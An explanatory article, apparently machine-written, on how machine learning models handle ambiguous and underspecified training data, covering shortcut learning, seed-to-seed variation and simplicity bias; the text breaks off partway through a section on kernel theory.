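# How machine learning models handle ambiguous and underspecified training data

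## What does it mean for training data to be ambiguous or underspecified?

Training data is ambiguous when more than one rule fits it. Almost any set of examples fits many rules that would give different answers on new inputs, and training returns only one of them. If it isn't the rule the trainers had in mind, the model can pass every ordinary test and still fail in a setting the examples never covered. Researchers have studied this problem as underspecification, shortcut learning and spurious correlation, and have found it in image classifiers, medical models, robots and language models.

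*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard example, a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it reached its low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass and every camel on sand, classifying the animal and classifying the background would both give the right label for every image, and nothing in the images or labels would show which task was intended.

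The thought experiment has a real precedent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), where Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the top tag was "cow", at 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water", "beach" and "no person", but not "cow".

### Some vocabulary

The cow-and-camel network is trained by supervised learning. Trainers supply inputs (photographs) with labels ("cow" or "camel"), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The training distribution is the source, real or idealised, from which those examples come. A model could memorise its examples, so trainers normally set some aside at random and test the finished model on them. This estimates held-out accuracy, meaning accuracy on fresh examples from the training distribution.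 The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that this is only an estimate because any test set is finite. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the training distribution. In the strict example, the held-out photographs also show cows on grass and camels on sand, so both rules score 100 per cent.

Distribution shift means that a model's inputs in use come from a different source than its training examples. Inputs that differ systematically from the training distribution are called out-of-distribution. Beery and colleagues measured the effect using pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06 per cent of new pictures from those locations and 41.04 per cent of pictures from nine other locations in the same region,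 which had the same animals but different scenery. A random split of the data would have hidden this difference, because shuffling mixes all the sources together. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that shuffling also discards evidence of which patterns stay the same across sources.

A feature is any property of the input that a rule can use, such as the animal's outline, the colour of the ground or a photographer's signature in the corner. The intended feature is the one the trainers want the model to use. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not in every setting where the model should work, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of pictures of land birds and water birds. If someone wanted to sort them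 by habitat, the background would be the intended feature and the bird would be the spurious one. A feature can also be spurious when its correlation with the label is not an accident of data collection, since water birds really do spend more time on water.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut feature. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in use, which define it as a feature that fails under distribution shift, one that lacks a causal link to the label, or one that breaks under small adversarial changes to the input. A feature can meet one definition but not another. For example, a feature with no causal link to the label may still predict it reliably everywhere the model is used, in which case it does no harm.

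*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "shortcut learning" for a set of failures that researchers had previously discussed separately, as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

The last term, inductive bias, refers to whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the data. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. The network learned location. A convolutional network applies the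 same filters at every position in the image, so it could not have learned the location rule, and the choice of architecture would have ruled out one of the candidates even with identical data.

### Counting the rules that fit

Even a clever algorithm needs such a bias, because the data alone don't determine the answer. A small counting example shows why.

We can describe each photograph by three yes/no features: whether the animal has a hump, whether the ground is grassy, and whether the sun is out. That gives 2^3 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "cow" or "camel" to each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The strict training set contains only four of the eight inputs, because it has no cows on sand and no camels on grass.

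| Hump | Grass | Sun | Training label | Animal rule | Background rule | Animal in sun, background in shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| no | yes | no | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| yes | no | yes | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| yes | no | no | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| no | no | yes | none | cow | camel | cow |
| no | no | no | none | cow | camel | camel |
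| yes | yes | yes | none | camel | cow | camel |
| yes | yes | no | none | camel | cow | cow |

The training labels determine the output for the first four rows but not the last four. Each of the last four could be "cow" or "camel", so 2^4 = 16 rules fit the training data perfectly. The table shows three of them, including a hybrid that nobody would intend. A vote among the sixteen does not help, because on each unlabeled row eight rules give "cow" and eight give "camel". In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove that, in general, with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs observed, k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and equal numbers of them give each label on every unobserved input.

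Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, and some people have concluded from them that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject that conclusion because it follows only if one treats all 256 rules as equally likely to be true, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Their criticism still allows the more modest conclusion that a procedure that takes in nothing except data must have some inductive bias built into it. The count doesn't show whether that bias is a good one.

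A learner needs some initial preference even if it gets the rest of its bias from experience, by noticing which sorts of rule worked on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as one example in a larger learning problem and repeat the same count, finding that the past problems fit every possible answer to the next one.

Simplicity is the usual criterion for choosing between rules that fit the training data equally well, but what counts as simple depends on how the inputs are described. artint.info's *7.6 Limitations*, a textbook chapter on learning, demonstrates this with logical variables, and the same is true of the photographs. Suppose each picture were described by its ground and by whether the animal is "at home" (cow on grass, camel on sand). The background rule would then need one feature. The animal rule would need both, because an animal is a camel if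 it is on sand and at home, or on grass and away from home. Most people find that description perverse, but nothing in the training labels rules it out. What real networks treat as simple, given pixels or text, has to be determined by experiment.

### Four situations that look alike

People call data "ambiguous" in at least four different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

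Sometimes several rules fit the data equally well. In the strict cow-and-camel set, for example, the animal rule and the background rule both score 100 per cent. Such ties also occur outside toy problems. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes three high-performing models of one breast-cancer dataset whose important genes did not overlap with those of ten ordinarily trained models. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a similar case with robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions. When an instruction and an irrelevant visual cue occur together in training, the robot can act on the cue and ignore the instruction.

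Training data are ambiguous between two features only when both predict the label perfectly or almost perfectly. If only 80 per cent of the cow pictures had grass in them, the exceptions would show that grass is not what makes something a cow, as *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) notes. A trained network may still rely on the grass. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found such reliance in tasks where the intended feature predicted the label perfectly and the spurious one did not. The failure in those tasks comes from the learner, because the data were enough to distinguish the two features.

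In other datasets, the shortcut improves prediction. Suppose the photographs are blurry, and the animal's outline gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the background gives it 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the background is right about twice as often (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.05 × 0.90), so the best predictor from these two clues follows the background. A model that ignored the background would lose five percentage points of held-out accuracy, and any procedure that selects for accuracy will reject it. But if the cows and camels appear on random ground, the same best predictor does no better than chance.

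One input can also have several correct outputs. For example, a photograph may show both a cow and a camel. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts 6,622 images with more than one correct label in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In such cases, the trainers may know exactly which rule they want, but the label format has room for only one answer. A model that returns a list or a set of probabilities can be entirely right.

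Finally, the labels or rewards may only approximate what the trainers want. If hurried workers labelled the photographs from thumbnails, and guessed from the scenery whenever the animal was too small to see, a model that predicts their labels perfectly has also learned their errors. Held-out accuracy will not reveal this, because the same workers labelled the held-out photographs. Similarly, developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting and confident wording among the surface traits that raise these scores whether or not the answer is better. When a reward model has learned such a shortcut, the shortcut becomes part of the goal the language model is trained towards.

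### Why more of the same data does not help

Of the four situations, more data of the same kind helps only when one input has several correct outputs, because repeated examples show how often each output occurs.

When rules are tied, a million more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand fill in the same four rows of the table and leave the same four open. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) states that, in general, no algorithm can tell spurious features from the intended ones when the spurious features separate the classes cleanly in training. If the background improves prediction, extra photographs only give a more precise estimate of how much it helps. If hurried workers supply the labels, a larger batch only contains more labels shaped by the same habits.

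A few cows on beaches, which a very large sample might include, would help only a little. If cows make up half the pictures and one cow in a thousand stands on sand, the background rule still scores 99.95 per cent, and few trainers would notice the shortfall. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, and Li and colleagues, writing about large language models in 2026, say that scaling up has still not solved the problem. Breaking the tie requires different data, such as many pictures of cows on sand, or information from outside the data about which feature matters. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform the task as desired.

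### Underspecified and structural failures

As the stray cows on the beach show, a useful definition of underspecification cannot require models to tie exactly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition that most later work uses. Let F be the set of all models that a training procedure could in principle produce. The risk of a model f in F is its average loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], over inputs X and labels Y drawn from the training distribution, where the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. The near-optimal set, F*, contains the models in F that the procedure could return with about the same, near-best risk. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many models, and this is harmful when those models behave differently away from the training distribution.

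D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Given only x + y = 10, a solver may return 3 and 7 or 5 and 5, and because both satisfy the equation, checking against it can't show which was wanted. Held-out accuracy likewise can't be used to choose among the members of F*, because they have all already passed that test. Which one training produces depends on something else, possibly something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start it. On this definition, underspecification is a property of the whole training procedure, so the same photographs can leave one architecture with many candidates and another with few, as in the stars and moons example.

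They contrast this with structural failure, where good held-out accuracy and good behaviour in use conflict. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and that judgement may have drawn on information absent from the picture, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use the ink. The ink would be missing in deployment, where the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis. The blurry cows and camels are also a case of structural failure, because the animal rule scores 90 per cent against the background rule's 95 and so falls outside F*. In the strict version with sharp photographs, both rules are in F*, and the trainers could have had the animal rule without losing held-out accuracy.

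The two kinds of failure also predict different results from repeated training. If the fault is structural, models trained in the same way should all show the same defect. If the procedure is underspecified, they may behave differently from one another outside the training distribution, and D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every application they examined. But a shared defect doesn't prove that the fault is structural, because an underspecified procedure with a strong inductive bias could also learn the background rule every time. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether a model that used the intended feature would have matched the others' held-out accuracy.

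## Do models trained in the same way learn the same rule?

Models trained in the same way can learn different rules even when their held-out accuracy is almost identical. D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with a model that has only two unknown numbers. The SIR model, a standard tool for forecasting epidemics, divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

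dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Here β is the number of people one case infects per day while everyone is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a case stays infectious.

At the start of an epidemic S is almost equal to N, so the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts give that rate but not β or D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.1 a day, so that cases double about once a week. Both of these fits match it:

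| | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| β (infections per case per day) | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| D (days infectious) | 10 | 4 |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People infected by each early case, β × D | 2 | 1.4 |
| Share of population infectious at the peak | about 15% | about 4.5% |
| Share of population infected in the end | about 80% | about 51% |

If fit A were right, a health service that planned with fit B would have less than a third of the hospital beds it needed.

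D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to simulated early counts using gradient descent, a method that reduces error step by step and is also used to train neural networks. The pair they got depended on the starting value of D, and pairs that fit the counts equally well could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists address this by using other information, such as measurements of how the virus behaves in patients, to narrow down D.

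### Retraining as a test

A neural network has millions of unknowns, and nobody can write down its near-optimal set the way one can list pairs of β and D. D'Amour and colleagues sample from the set instead, by retraining. They mostly vary the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed typically determines the network's initial weights and the order in which training presents the examples. The protocol has four steps:

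1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the seed or some other choice that should not matter.
2. Confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out accuracy.
3. Run every model on stress tests, which are evaluations built to show which rule a model follows where held-out accuracy cannot.
4. Check whether the stress-test results vary by a large amount, whether held-out accuracy fails to predict the variation, and whether the variation is systematic.

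The last step rules out some mundane explanations for the spread in stress-test scores. The models with the best held-out accuracy might also do best on the stress test, in which case trainers could simply pick those. The scores might also vary because the test set is small, which can happen even when the models are equally good.

Stress tests come in three kinds. A stratified test splits the ordinary test set into groups, such as cows in sun and cows in shade, and compares accuracy between them. It can only use combinations that the test set contains, so it would find nothing wrong in the strict cow-and-camel data, which has no cows on sand. A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the training distribution in a chosen way, such as photographs taken on beaches. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and compares the outputs. If pasting a cow from a pasture onto sand changes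 the predicted label, the model was using the background.

All three kinds also work on a single model. Repeating them across seeds shows whether the training procedure determines the behaviour or leaves it to chance. This can miss some variation, because the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in training. Even if fifty seeds give the same result, a different optimiser might give another.

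### What the 2020 experiments found

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. The models' accuracy on held-out images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed affected accuracy much more for some image changes than for others.

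Pairs of these models gave different labels to 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures and to 51 per cent of pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Part of that increase arises because the models got only 26 per cent of ObjectNet right, and models that make more errors have more chances to make different ones. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' accuracies varied more than they would if errors were scattered at random. They did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.203).

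The medical results were mixed. Ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random initialisation of their fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the ten gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types, but their estimates for the new camera were inaccurate in different ways. The evidence from ten models that identify skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy seemed to vary between models within individual skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation in three of the four types tested, and the fourth result (p = 0.03) is not strong evidence given that there were four tests.

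Language models trained in the same way can differ in how closely they follow social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving 100 models. On a task that involved scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning, every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The models also scored how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the gap in these two scores and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. The models' ranking by task score was only weakly related to their ranking by this gender correlation (ρ = 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones),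 so a model could be accurate without strongly following the stereotype.

D'Amour and colleagues' largest experiment varied the inputs to a polygenic risk score instead of the seed. Such a score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Many variants almost always occur together, so researchers keep one from each cluster. The experiment compared 1,000 scores built from different choices of variants. All performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The correlation between the scores' rankings in the two groups was 0.135, so picking the best score on British data would have barely helped to find one that also worked well on non-British participants.

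D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. When they altered the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, two networks that differed only in random seed both changed their decisions, but mostly at different points in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the timestamps predicted just as well on held-out data, so the networks didn't need to rely on time of day.

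*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the records of 85,432 prostate-cancer patients. Clinicians expect that a higher cancer stage never improves a patient's chance of survival if everything else stays fixed. Two types of model trained on the same data broke this expectation in different ways. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and found that building those constraints into the training did not hurt performance.

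### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had noticed long before 2020 that many different models can fit one dataset about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) gives a typical formal version. One chooses a reference model f₀ that performs acceptably and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set then contains every model f of the chosen type whose error rate on a test set satisfies

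err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε

A Rashomon set is close to the near-optimal set, but it can include models that no ordinary training run would return. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can list the whole set for some simple models, including certain decision trees. For neural networks they have to sample it, for example by changing the random seed.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in a Rashomon set make different predictions for the same case. It can happen without any distribution shift. Two yes/no classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 20 per cent of ordinary held-out cases if they make their errors on different ones. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses lending to explain why this matters. If one model refuses an applicant a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, the applicant can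 fairly ask what justified the refusal.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive recent measurement of disagreement between medical models in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 image classifiers on blood cells, abdominal scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays, in groups of 50 whose members differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, they counted a patient's image as unstable unless all 50 models agreed on it. The unstable share ranged from 1.2 per cent for one architecture on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasounds.

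The 50 per cent figure needs some care because an image counts as unstable if just one of the 50 models disagrees, and the ultrasound dataset has only 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, models can differ by many points in measured accuracy and still be statistically indistinguishable. Lockfisch and colleagues could detect many more of the differences when they compared models image by image with the best of each 50. On one set of abdominal scans, only 12 per cent of the other models were still indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. So some of this disagreement is between better and worse models. The blood-cell models were all about 99 per cent accurate, so they had little room to disagree.

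A hospital could train several models and refer a case to a doctor whenever they disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this generally makes the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable, but leaves some patients without an automatic answer. It also doesn't catch errors that all the models share, and they found such errors in the X-ray data. Measuring the disagreement takes fairly little computation. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied set of models closely matched one measure of disagreement computed from about two million decision trees.

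### Language models trained more than once

Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so most repeated runs use small ones. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Within each size, the runs had similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests, apart from two unstable runs. They agreed less closely on individual answers, with κ settling at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four equally common answers, two runs with that κ would choose the same answer to about five questions in eight.

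In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can bark has slept" becomes "Has the dog that can bark slept?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "Can the dog that bark has slept?" The two rules agree on simple sentences such as "My unicorn does move", and every question in the training data fit both. Zhao and colleagues then tested models trained from 80 random seeds on sentences where the rules differ. Most of the six-layer models followed the English rule every time, while some followed the cruder rule every time. The other sentences in the training data affected how likely a model was to learn each rule, but some seeds learned the cruder rule even when all of those sentences favoured the English one.

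Fine-tuning also adds variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models of 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on a Greek reasoning test. That gap was larger than any effect of better data or training methods that they had been trying to interpret. All three models still reasoned in Greek, which the fine-tuning examples had demonstrated directly. Three runs are too few to say how often the low score would recur.

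Safety behaviour can also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. The harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of that range reflects randomness in how the model generates its answers. Every run produced a model more harmful than the original.

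### Do scale and pretraining remove the variation?

Several measurements suggest that larger models and better pretraining might make these differences disappear. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word probabilities of models from the PolyPythias runs. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike across seeds, but the smallest never did. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code by reinforcement learning. Scores varied across seeds by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and by about half a point or less at 32 billion. In *MLToolBench* (2026), the scores of three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of one point on both familiar and out-of-distribution tasks.

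But stable average scores are weak evidence that models learned the same rule. The ResNet-50 models also had stable averages on ImageNet, and their differences appeared only under stress tests. The out-of-distribution result in *MLToolBench* is more informative, but all three of its runs started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of an already trained model. The runs therefore shared whatever that model had already learned, and the experiment measured only the variation added by the last stage of training.

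Earlier training can matter more. In the BERT experiments, models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, isolated the effect by pretraining 278 small language models that differed only in seed. The models learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute an angle from four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on sets of cities that mixed the two groups.

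The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, and the typical model reached 89 per cent accuracy on new examples like those used in fine-tuning. On the mixtures, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Models with lower pretraining loss did somewhat better overall, but only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as expected by chance. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference.

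Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations of the cities. When they trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activity, accuracy on the mixtures rose to about 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs left them near the bottom of the range. The setup is small and artificial, but it shows that fine-tuning can reveal a difference that was nearly invisible in pretraining loss.

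Pretraining reduced some of the variation in D'Amour and colleagues' image experiments. They fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier from a single checkpoint pretrained on about 300 million images. The copies' pairwise disagreement on ObjectNet was 25 per cent, half that of ResNet-50. The standard deviation fell from 2.4 points to 0.8 on pixelated images, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

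Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest why scale has mixed effects. One experiment partly reset two pretrained Qwen models and trained each 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. At 0.5 billion parameters, the model learned to answer in the required format in some runs and failed almost completely in others. At 1.5 billion, it learned the format in every run. The training data in this experiment had a right answer, whereas in the grammar experiment both rules fit the training questions. There, three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and mostly scored around 70 per cent, while six-layer models usually settled on one rule, but not always the same one. Greater scale can therefore reduce the variation that comes from failing to learn what the data show, without making models learn the same rule when two rules fit the data.

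Nobody has published a comparable test on the largest models. Such a test would require pretraining one of them several times. The largest models that van der Wal and colleagues list as repeatedly pretrained are a set of ten with 7 billion parameters each, which are not public. Developers usually build many products from one pretrained checkpoint, so those products may behave alike even if pretraining again would have produced a model with a different rule.

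## Which rule does a neural network prefer when several fit the data?

When several rules fit the training data, a neural network usually learns the one that is easiest to extract from its inputs. The random seed can change the outcome, but the candidates do not start with equal chances. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias: networks learn simple rules before complex ones, and often instead of them. ("Prefer" is shorthand here for what training tends to produce.)

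### Predictivity and availability

Two properties of a feature affect whether a network will use it. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label in training, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In a photograph, the colour of the ground is more available than an animal's outline, because the colour fills thousands of pixels and needs little processing, while the outline changes with the animal's pose, distance and angle. A learner that used only statistics would favour the more predictive feature, so availability has to explain any preference that predictivity does not.

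In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested features that predict the label equally well. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties always matched the label, and trained two standard image classifiers on them. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each property from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to read than shape when both matched the label, and shape was easier to read than texture when those two did. Untrained networks with random weights showed the same order. In one architecture, the less readable of the two matching features sometimes became harder to read than it was before training, although it predicted every label.

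This order does not hold for every dataset. Classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's availability depends on both its type and how it appears in the images.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether availability could outweigh predictivity. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the list carried an easy feature, which a single layer of a network can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two values is true. Neither value predicts the answer on its own, so the network has to combine them. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, while the easy feature's predictivity varied. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 per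 cent of the time, although using the hard feature alone would have made the network right more often. However, the network had only 256 training examples, which may have been too few to make the hard feature worth learning.

Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's predictiveness and availability separately. They hid two features in inputs of 100 numbers and made one more available by amplifying its signal. Because the features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would have made some use of both. The researchers therefore counted as bias only a network's reliance on the more available feature beyond that classifier's. When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. Networks without nonlinear units, which can only compute weighted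 sums of their inputs, showed relatively little bias.

The same pattern appeared in images. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learned from pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. It favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller one's colour was the better predictor. Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, yet the network relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted. Networks may therefore learn backgrounds partly because backgrounds take up more of the picture.

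### How an easy feature crowds out a hard one

A network may rely on an easy feature because it learns that feature first, which leaves less error to drive further learning. Classifiers usually train on the logistic (or cross-entropy) loss, which adjusts the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. At the start, the cow-and-camel network gives each label a probability of about 0.5. Once it has learned to associate grass with cows, it might give "cow" a probability of 0.98 for a cow in a pasture. That photograph then adjusts the weights in proportion to 0.02 instead of 0.5, so it contributes 25 times less to learning the animal's outline. In a 2021 analysis cited by Hermann and colleagues, Pezeshki and colleagues found that some predictive features went unlearned because others had already reduced the loss, an effect they named gradient starvation.

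Other studies have found that networks learn simple rules first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier accounts for most of what a network learns early in training, before it learns more complex functions. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, typically learn patterns that involve few inputs before patterns that involve many, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Training continues towards a more complex rule if the simple one leaves many errors, but is unlikely to if almost none remain.

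LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can suppress the intended feature in this way. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small batches of examples.) Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, which is XOR again. The third number, x₃, equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples, and the other numbers are noise. XOR therefore plays the part of the animal and x₃ the part of the ground, while λ is the share of pictures with a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The intended rule is right every time and the shortcut is not, so a perfect learner would have no reason to keep the shortcut.

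The proof concerns a two-layer network that receives fresh examples at every step, so it cannot succeed by memorising them. It assumes large batches, a sufficiently wide network, a small learning rate and small initial weights. It also assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions become rarer as the inputs get longer. Under these conditions, as d grows, accuracy on the ordinary examples approaches 100 per cent and accuracy on the exceptions approaches zero. This happens even when the network sees about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if x₃ were noise.

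Training goes through three phases in the proof:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the sign that makes it useful for predicting the label.
2. Both features then grow exponentially. The shortcut has a large head start, because x₃ predicts the label by itself while x₁ and x₂ do so only in combination. The initial push towards XOR is weaker by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network follows x₃ on almost every input.
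3. For the rest of training, the network is already confident on the ordinary examples. The XOR feature's growth shrinks exponentially as that confidence rises, and it never catches up.

The network can still learn XOR when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. The shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches its accuracy, and training on the exceptions continues to move the network towards XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network contained both rules.

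LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they analysed an idealised version with one neuron. The XOR feature there grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 if one example in ten is an exception, 0.09 if one in a hundred is, and 0.014 if one in a thousand is. XOR would take roughly thirty times as long to overtake the shortcut with one exception in a thousand as with one in ten. A trainer who stopped when held-out accuracy levelled off could easily stop before that happened.

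### What kernel theory adds

Researchers also study simplicity bias through the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes the whole process solvable on paper. The labels can then be split into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. The error in pattern i shrinks as

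e^(−ηκᵢt)

where η is the learning rate, t is training time and κᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with a larger eigenvalue is therefore learned faster. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the second still has 63 per cent of its error when the first is down to 1 per cent.

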